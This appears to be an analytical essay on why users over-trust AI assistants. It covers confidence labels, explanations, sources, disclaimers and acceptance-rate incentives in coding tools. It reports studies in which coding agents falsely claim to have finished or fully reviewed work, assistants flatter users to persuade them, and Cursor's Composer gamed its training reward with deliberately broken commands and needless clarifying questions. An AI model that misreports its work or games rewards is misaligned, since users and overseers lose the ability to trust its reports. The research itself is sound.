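Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 Americans who use AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication. Half of the answers were wrong; one, for example, advised watering a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

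On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same participants also gave correct answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a meaningless label affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, and participants only rated a screenshot, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the answer or looked it up. People's difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying than the size of the label's effect.

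In separate interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from its sources. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. An 85% label could therefore stop her from checking, even though the chatbot's estimated chance of error was about one in seven.

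When an assistant expresses uncertainty, people become more cautious, but not necessarily about the answers that are wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on the wording. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a model's advice and answered again. Highlighting the uncertain parts of the advice reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow, so they presumably became warier of good advice too.

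People may also respond to uncertainty by losing interest. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults, some of whom saw AI search results with the uncertain passages highlighted in orange. That group trusted the results less, clicked on fewer links and spent less time on the results than people who saw no highlighting. Trust fell even when the display also marked high-confidence passages in green. A company that accurately highlights uncertainty might therefore make its product less popular without getting users to check more.

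Training may also push models to sound certain. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites the explanation that developers tune models on which answers people prefer, and that people prefer the ones that sound more certain.

Flattery is a different problem because it concerns the user rather than the answer. An assistant can praise a question and then hedge its reply, or give an overconfident reply without praise. A compliment on someone's writing style has little to do with checking, but if a user describes a faulty discount rule and the assistant replies, "You've clearly thought this through," the user has less reason to test the rule.

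Some evidence suggests that flattery makes people easier to persuade. In four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Of the strategies identified in the conversations, flattering the participant was the one most associated with success. This is also a correlation, and a model might flatter people more once they start to agree with it. The models had also been told to persuade, which ordinary assistants aren't usually trying to do.

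### Explanations and links that few people open

A person who can't judge an answer directly may still spot a bad step in the explanation. But an explanation can also make an answer feel as if someone has already checked it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and source links with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model named Theta, which was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

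| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more than its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are more useful. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good design should. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

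Explanations can still help users overall. If an assistant were right 90% of the time and people responded as they did in this experiment, they would end up with the correct answer 74% of the time with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. With the explanation, they would accept more of the wrong answers but reject fewer of the right ones. That is a good trade for trivia but not for medication doses, where a wrong answer can do far more harm.

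Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants said they were likely to ask one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it included an explanation.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Some people noticed such contradictions, but most still accepted the answers. Agreement was 70% when an explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

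The result was similar in a more practical setting. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked information that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that offered them. Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people open more sources. Even those who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were generally accurate.

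Participants spent about twice as long on a question when they opened sources, and they had little to lose by being wrong, so skipping the sources was fairly sensible. People may open more when a question matters to them. In a survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. Reading the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks occasionally can still leave nearly every link unopened.

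Links can reassure people who don't read them. In Li and Aral's experiment, broken or invented references increased trust about as much as valid ones. But the references also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that when people had checked random, irrelevant citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. That comparison is based on only 193 checked answers, but it suggests that people can recognise a useless citation once they look at it.

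### Reports that the work is done

A coding agent that has worked for an hour usually finishes with a summary, and a user who has stopped approving each step may read little else. Agents that work on websites also finish with summaries. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a shopping agent that might report in its summary that it found a product meeting all the user's requirements, when it had failed to set the right filters and missed a suitable option. The user can discover this only by reviewing the agent's steps.

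*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. It found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the records.

In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Another agent ran a tool that checks code for problems, but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked. It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

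Such reports are hard to catch because most of what they contain is true. The 225 tests did pass, but they didn't check whether the code had reached the right place. Some of the errors were minor, such as a wrong count of to-do items, so the 37% doesn't mean that more than a third of the work had failed. Resolving a typical challenged case took three more messages from the user and five to six minutes of the agent's time. Cases that nobody noticed may have caused more trouble.

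Users have complained about the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 of the failures it collected (10.3%) as agents misreporting their actions. One user learned only later that an agent had not changed one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how often agents hide gaps in their work. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a payment service's code before its release, and to report what they had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it, yet the agent left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs.

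The agent admitted the gap in only about a fifth of these incomplete reviews. It falsely claimed to have read everything in 53% and didn't mention the gap in another 27%. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled the user in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest version of GPT-5.6.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. A false claim of completeness is harmful because it persuades users not to look again.

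These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. Some of the models also now have successors. But long, tedious reviews are the kind of work people most want to hand over.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage these claims. If a grader sees only a convincing final summary, an agent that admits to skipping files may score worse than one that claims to have read them all. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

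Reading the full record of an agent's work is not an easy remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked through a list of an agent's steps, with summaries in between, and still missed small errors with important effects.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a warning under the conversation that AI can make mistakes. Most users already know this. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month.

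There is little good evidence on whether such warnings change what people do. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short passages of advice with a warning in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the warning had influenced them. But people who saw no warning still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question was clearly a poor measure of the warning's influence. Some participants took the AI warning as a sign of honesty, and one said that it increased their confidence in the information.

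*To Rely or Not to Rely?* provides stronger evidence, because it measured people's decisions. It tested a disclaimer alongside the uncertainty highlighting, with much the same outcome. Its methods reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow. So a warning can change behaviour, at least in an experiment where people see it next to a question they have to answer. It may have less effect on someone who has seen it under every answer for a year, for the same reason that people stop reading permission prompts.

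Learning the correct answer afterwards works much better. In a study by Jones and colleagues, some participants talked to an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer every time. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, this assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an assistant that had always been right. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. Participants weren't supposed to look anything up, so they had only the conversation to judge by.

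A programmer often learns within minutes that an answer was wrong, because the code fails. Someone who asks about a tax rule may not find out for a year, if ever, and could keep trusting a bad source in the meantime.

If a warning changes behaviour so little, its main effect may be to make errors the user's responsibility, because when one causes harm, the company can point out that it told the user to check. If a person asks 40 questions a day and 5% of the answers are wrong, checking each answer for three minutes would take two hours and find at most two errors. Hardly anyone will do that, and for most questions it would be foolish to try.

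None of these studies measured whom people blame or showed that companies add warnings for this reason. The warnings are true, and removing them wouldn't help anyone. The objection is to treating them as a safeguard, particularly when the answer above them is confident, neatly formatted and full of links that most people won't open.

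## Whether companies are rewarded for unreviewed acceptance

A common explanation for designs that discourage checking is that companies earn more when people accept an assistant's output without reading it. The argument has five premises:

1. Acceptance is easy to measure.
2. Companies tune their products to increase it.
3. The measure counts a careless acceptance the same as a careful one.
4. Revenue grows as people use the product more and produce more with it.
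5. The cost of the errors people miss comes later or falls on someone else.

If all five premises are true, a company could discourage review even if nobody there wants to. The premises about measurement are well supported, but whether the one about revenue is true depends on how the company charges.

### An easy number to collect

A code editor must detect when it shows a suggestion and when the user presses Tab, so recording the acceptance rate takes almost no extra work. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog calls the measure "easy to instrument". GitLab's chief technology officer, Sabrina Farmer, told LeadDev that companies paying for these tools want to know how many people engage with them, and can use the acceptance rate to compare products.

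It is much harder to record whether the programmer read the suggestion. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, point out that Copilot's logs contain each suggestion and the user's response, but not whether the user was checking the code, thinking about something else or looking at documentation in between. In an earlier study, they had 21 programmers review 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing at the time. Adding these labels, which the logs lack, raised a model's accuracy at predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%.

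The acceptance rate was losing favour by mid-2025. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of DX, which analyses the work of software teams, strongly advised against using it as a key measure of productivity. Arbel worried that programmers whose managers watch the number would accept more code to look efficient. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, also describes managers who set quotas for AI-generated code. An employer with such a quota rewards unreviewed acceptance more directly than the company selling the assistant does, although the employer also has to deal with any problems in the code.

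### Models trained on the Tab key

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot "was optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". GitHub had some reason to trust this measure. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched the usage logs of about 2,000 Copilot users, who accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, with their answers to a survey. Acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive they felt than any other single measure, including how much of the accepted code stayed in the file.

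The link was weak, though, with a correlation of 0.24, so acceptance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, also concede that raising the acceptance rate might please programmers without making them any faster. In *The Golden Metrics*, an employee of Codeium, a rival to Copilot, says the acceptance rate matters because people get "a little dopamine boost" when they press Tab to accept a suggestion. The more chances they have to press it, the employee says, the more useful they think the tool is.

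Ziegler and colleagues warned against pursuing acceptance alone, because a company could raise the acceptance rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other. Mozannar and colleagues tested a version of this by training a model to predict acceptance and using it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 Python problems. When the file already contained at least one line of the solution, the amount with the highest predicted acceptance was no more than the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). GitHub similarly concluded about its own product that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour short, simple suggestions.

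This is a real fault, but critics of unreviewed acceptance have a different concern, which is that people accept suggestions without checking them. Output from a product tuned only for acceptance may be easier to check than output from one that offers whole functions, because its suggestions are shorter and quicker to read.

Cursor trains its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor assigns each outcome a number, called a reward, and adjusts the model to raise its average reward. Sending the new version to users and collecting their responses for the next round takes up to two hours.

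Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple rule. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If *a* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25.

This is above zero only when *a* is more than 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. Cursor's actual rule also depends on the size of the suggestion and what the model could suggest next.

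The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions, they would now still accept about 30 of 79, while the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49. So nearly all of the improvement came from removing suggestions that people didn't want, which saves them time but hardly increases the number they accept.

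### If one user in ten accepts everything

The simple rule gives the model the same reward for an accepted suggestion whether or not the user read it. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions, and who probably gets no extra work done. Training on this developer's behaviour would still reward the model for every accidental acceptance.

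Suppose, using invented figures, that careful users accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time. The average reward for showing it is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, or −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. If one user in ten instead accepts everything, overall acceptance rises to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28%, and the average reward rises to +0.03. The model then learns to show the suggestion, even though careful users still reject it 80% of the time.

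| Share of users who accept everything | Overall acceptance | Average reward | Does the model show the suggestion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −0.05 | No |
| 5% | 24% | −0.01 | No |
| 10% | 28% | +0.03 | Yes |
| 20% | 36% | +0.11 | Yes |

With these figures, the model's behaviour changes once just over one user in 16 accepts everything. Cursor hasn't said how many of its users do this. Careful users reject plenty of correct code because they were about to write something else, so some of the extra suggestions would be correct.

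The illustration assumes that the model can't distinguish careless users from careful ones. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance rate was one of the two most important predictors of whether they would accept the next suggestion. They propose using such predictions to hide suggestions that a developer would probably reject, and the company already used a simpler filter. A personalised filter would hide the suggestion in the illustration from careful users. But it would hide almost nothing from users who accept everything, and they are the least likely to catch a mistake.

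The formula that Mozannar and colleagues use to decide whether a suggestion saves time has a similar effect. If the suggestion appears instantly, it is worth showing only when the chance of acceptance is at least

checking time ÷ (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion).

Suppose a piece of code takes 60 seconds to write by hand and 20 seconds to edit after accepting it. The threshold is 10 ÷ (60 − 20) = 25% for a programmer who spends 10 seconds checking the code, and 5% for one who glances at it for 2 seconds. The formula treats checking only as lost time and has no term for an unnoticed error, which was *L* in the earlier rule for when a review is worth doing.

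Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well enough to use the formula directly, so they filtered suggestions by predicted acceptance instead. In data from 535 programmers at Microsoft, their filter could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected about 95% of those. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

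Companies also use these numbers to choose between versions of a product. GitHub tests improved completion models on real users before releasing them, and acceptance rate is one of the measures. Suppose a company judges its interface the same way, and its users accept 280 of 1,000 suggestions. It then tests a display that marks risky lines, which leads users to notice errors in 20 of the 280 and reject them. The acceptance rate falls from 28% to 26%, so the company would drop the better display if it looked only at that number.

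### Code that stays in the file

GitHub responded to the problems with measuring acceptance by also counting the characters that users accept and then keep. Its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub also runs generated code to see whether it builds and passes tests, and has language experts and a separate model judge its quality. These checks can find bad code that users would have accepted without noticing its flaws.

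Counting retained code corrects for suggestions that people accept and soon delete, but it doesn't show that anyone read the rest. Suppose a programmer accepts 100 suggestions for the shop, ten of which have a wrong discount condition. A careful programmer rewrites those ten and leaves 90 unchanged, while a careless one keeps all 100. If the measure is the number of unchanged suggestions, the assistant scores higher with the careless programmer. GitHub's count of characters would narrow the gap, since fixing a condition may change only a character or two, but the assistant would still score higher for the errors that the careless programmer missed.

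Retention is a better measure when errors show up quickly, because people remove code that crashes whether or not they read it first. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, the average user had changed or removed 36% of accepted suggestions within 30 seconds and 54% within ten minutes, although 76% were still mostly intact then. Pressing Tab is therefore often the start of a review, so a quick acceptance isn't always an unreviewed one. GitHub's *Research: How GitHub Copilot helps improve developer productivity* similarly reports that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point. But ten minutes is too short to reveal slower errors, such as a wrong discount that nobody notices until the shop does its accounts.

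Code that lasts for months may never have been reviewed. Gao and colleagues found that most AI-assisted pull requests made by people were merged without outside feedback, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) cites research on agents' pull requests that were merged with almost no review.

Codeium proposed a different replacement, characters per opportunity, which multiplies the acceptance rate by how often the tool shows a suggestion and by the length of accepted suggestions. This prevents a company from scoring well by showing only a few easy suggestions, and Codeium claimed that nobody could game it. But a user who accepts a long function without reading it raises the number more than one who reads and accepts a single line. Rewarding length can also cause problems in training. An early version of GitHub's new model produced longer completions padded with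 comments, and GitHub had to add penalties to stop this.

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on signals that arrive later than a press of the Tab key. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on how people respond to its work and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the share of edits that stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, and the share of users sending a dissatisfied follow-up message fell by 3.13%. Both changes are good signs, but users would also keep more edits and complain less if they checked the work less carefully.

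Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. In another case, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall.

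In the second case, a poorly designed reward made the model consult users too often, the opposite of what the critics' argument implies. Cursor still wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a small detail in the reward can apparently change how often users get a chance to correct a misunderstanding, even if nobody intended that change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. This is true of errors that users notice. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a user who is happy with a discount page that charges the wrong amount won't remove the edit or complain, so it would count as a success in training. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs and users judge a finished result. That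 should help with pages that plainly don't work, but not with errors that people can't see in the result.

### Paying by the seat and by the token

Under a flat subscription, more use doesn't bring in more revenue. Before June 2026, a Copilot user could pay the same for a quick question as for a several-hour agent session, and GitHub (2026) wrote that it had absorbed much of the rising cost. A programmer who accepted everything and kept an agent busy all day could therefore be unprofitable. GitHub needed people to renew, so it had a reason to care how productive they felt, but no reason to maximize use.

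GitHub changed this on 1 June. Monthly prices stayed the same, at $10 or $39 for an individual and $19 or $39 per user for an organisation, but each plan now includes credits worth the price of the subscription. Chats and agents use these credits according to the number of tokens they process, and customers on paid plans can buy more. Autocomplete suggestions don't use credits, so GitHub earns no extra revenue when a user accepts one more of them, even though companies have relied on the acceptance rate most for autocomplete.

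Microsoft is moving the same way with its office assistant for smaller businesses. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that from 2 November the subscription covers everyday work, while complex or long-running agent work can use credits that Microsoft bills separately.

Usage pricing can reward a company when users skip review, because they can then run more jobs. It doesn't reward acceptance itself, since an agent uses the same number of tokens whether the user keeps its work or throws it away. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes and $2 in credits to do a job, and reviewing the job takes 20 minutes. A user who reviews each job before starting the next gets through two an hour and spends $4, while a user who skips review gets through six and spends $12. Automatic approval, now the default in Claude Code, also lets an agent do more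 in an hour, because the agent spends less time waiting for a person.

The difference would be smaller for someone who runs other agents while reviewing. People who review also pay for more work when they send a job back, and people who don't may pay later to have an agent find out what went wrong. GitHub also has to cover the cost of computing, so more revenue doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Usage pricing therefore gives companies a reason to want people to use agents more, but only an indirect reason to want them to skip review.

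Charging by usage also gives customers a reason to look at what they are buying. Wasted work is hard to see under a flat fee, but a manager who gets a bill for six jobs may well ask which ones were useful. GitHub lets organisations cap spending for each user. It also charges credits for Copilot's automated code review, plus a fee for the machine time. It can therefore earn money from checking code as well as from writing it, but it earns nothing extra when a person reads the diff.

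### Errors that appear later

In companies, AI-written code creates extra work for reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using about 300 million work records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Adopting agents led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar gap. Developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released didn't rise as much.

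These results support the claim that someone else bears part of the burden. They also show that many firms still review agents' code and send more of it back, so careless acceptance is far from universal.

A firm that employs both the author and the reviewer pays for their work, and it can switch to an assistant whose code needs less repair. This is probably the best reply to the critics, since a company that sells bad code should lose customers. The reply works when customers can tell what caused the trouble. A shop owner whose website crashes the same afternoon an agent changes it knows what to blame. But if the change makes the shop charge slightly too much for three months, the owner may blame their own instructions, an employee or some later change, and may also find that competing assistants make the same mistake. The overcharged shoppers never chose the assistant, so they can't punish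 its maker by switching.

### Slot machines and the feeling of speed

Thomas, writing for fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, compares vibe coding to gambling. Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once, so someone can bet 20 cents, get 15 back, and still hear the sounds of a win. Thomas uses gambling researchers' term for this, a "loss disguised as a win", and calls the absorbed state in which people keep playing "dark flow". An agent can have a similar effect when it quickly produces hundreds of lines of code that turn out to have hidden bugs or to be too complex to change. Thomas quotes Armin Ronacher, a well-known developer who spent two months building tools with Claude and felt great about many of them, then realised he didn't use them or they didn't work as he had thought.

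The comparison to gambling describes the feedback problem well. A programmer who doesn't read the code can see immediately that there is a lot of it, but may not find the bugs for weeks. The comparison fits the business less well, because a casino keeps the money its players lose, while the maker of an assistant gains nothing directly from hidden bugs. Assistants also often produce working software.

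Thomas also writes that language models are "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction", because developers tune them to give answers that people like. Such tuning can encourage flattery, but that is very different from designing sounds to make a loss feel like a win. Codeium's remark about dopamine is closer to what Thomas describes, though it comes from only one company's blog post.

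Thomas's main evidence that programmers misjudge their own productivity is an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. As Willison describes it, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took a set of tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025, yet they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

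If acceptance tracks how productive people feel, as GitHub found in 2022, and that feeling can be wrong by almost 40 percentage points, a company that tunes its product for acceptance may improve that feeling more than people's actual productivity. Other research also relies on people's own sense of their productivity. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that surveys are the most common evidence on developers' productivity, and that people who accept more suggestions generally report feeling more productive. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on coding assistants and found stronger benefits in people's perceptions than in objective measures.

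The finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones, although the uncertainty in both estimates includes no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

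AI tools have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

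People can overestimate how much AI helps them even when it does help. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, gave lower answers about value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

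People who judge an assistant by how fast it feels may overestimate its value. METR (2026) analyzed seven employees' work with Claude Code and estimated that the assisted tasks went between 1.5 and 13 times faster, but treated these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. Faster work may add little value if, for example, people build dashboards that nobody needs because each one takes only ten minutes.

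Companies can reply that users want speed. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The median respondent to the survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. A company that removes a pause is often doing what its customers asked. But customers notice the speed immediately and may not learn until much later whether the work was right, so their enthusiasm is better evidence that they like the product than that they no longer need to check its output.

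### Evidence of intent

None of this proves that any company wants people to accept code unread. GitHub's researchers publicly warned in 2022 against relying on the acceptance rate alone, and GitHub later explained why it had adopted other measures. Cursor published an account of how its model had exploited the rewards. A company trying to stop people from reading code would have little reason to draw attention to such problems.

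Codeium's post is the clearest evidence of a company deliberately putting how its product feels ahead of what it does. Its author writes that it is "probably fine" to give up a little of what Codeium calls real value for a large rise in the acceptance rate, because acceptance makes people think the tool is more useful. But the choice was about which suggestions to show, and the author doesn't propose making them harder to check. He or she also warns against taking the trade too far, and says most other products do.

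A company's internal records of its experiments could settle the matter. Suppose a company tested a display that helped people catch more errors, then abandoned it because the acceptance rate fell. The company would have knowingly kept a design that led people to skip worthwhile checks. That fits the earlier definition of a dark pattern, even if the company only wanted a higher acceptance rate. The accounts from GitHub, Cursor and Codeium describe no such case, but a company would be unlikely to publicize one.

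## Designs that make users think before accepting

A company that wanted its users to check answers more could add a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors already use a few, such as a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" before they settle on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improves their diagnoses more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

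Forcing functions and permission prompts both interrupt people, but a forcing function requires an action that is harder to do without thinking. People can respond to a permission prompt by pressing Enter out of habit.

When the shop owner asks for the discount function, the assistant could first ask the owner to write down what an order of exactly $100 should cost. People who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it, so an independent guess gives them something to compare it with. The assistant could instead wait 30 seconds before showing the code, in the hope that the owner uses the time to work out what the code should do. Or it could show the code only when the owner clicks a button, since people may look more carefully at advice they request than at advice they get automatically.

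Other designs make users think after the assistant has done some work. The assistant could show the owner a plan and ask them to identify its assumptions, such as whether the shop stores prices in dollars or cents. Before a pull request is merged into the shared project, a program could require its author to explain the change or pass a short quiz on it.

### The experiment with plates of food

Before their experiment, Buçinca and colleagues knew of no design shown to reduce overreliance on AI. They recruited 260 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the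 main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

Each person worked with two of six designs, assigned at random. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The other three were forcing functions. The first made people decide before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their minds. The second made them wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

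The researchers kept the results of 199 people and excluded the rest, mostly because they had picked, in more than half of the questions, ingredients that weren't on the plate. The table shows how the 199 did on the first choice, finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

| | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | AI advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
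| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

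Forcing people to think also made no significant difference to their results over all the questions, apparently because it led them to reject some good advice. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the percentages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they simply saw its advice, but about 67% of the time if they also faced a forcing function. That five-point loss on three-quarters of the questions cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the rest.

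That five-point loss is small enough to be chance. If it is real, though, forcing raises accuracy only when the share of wrong advice, *q*, satisfies

19*q* > 5(1 − *q*),

which means that the AI must be wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing people to think about every answer would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This could still be a good trade if accepting a wrong answer did far more damage than rejecting a right one, as with a medication dose. For ordinary questions, it becomes a worse trade as models improve.

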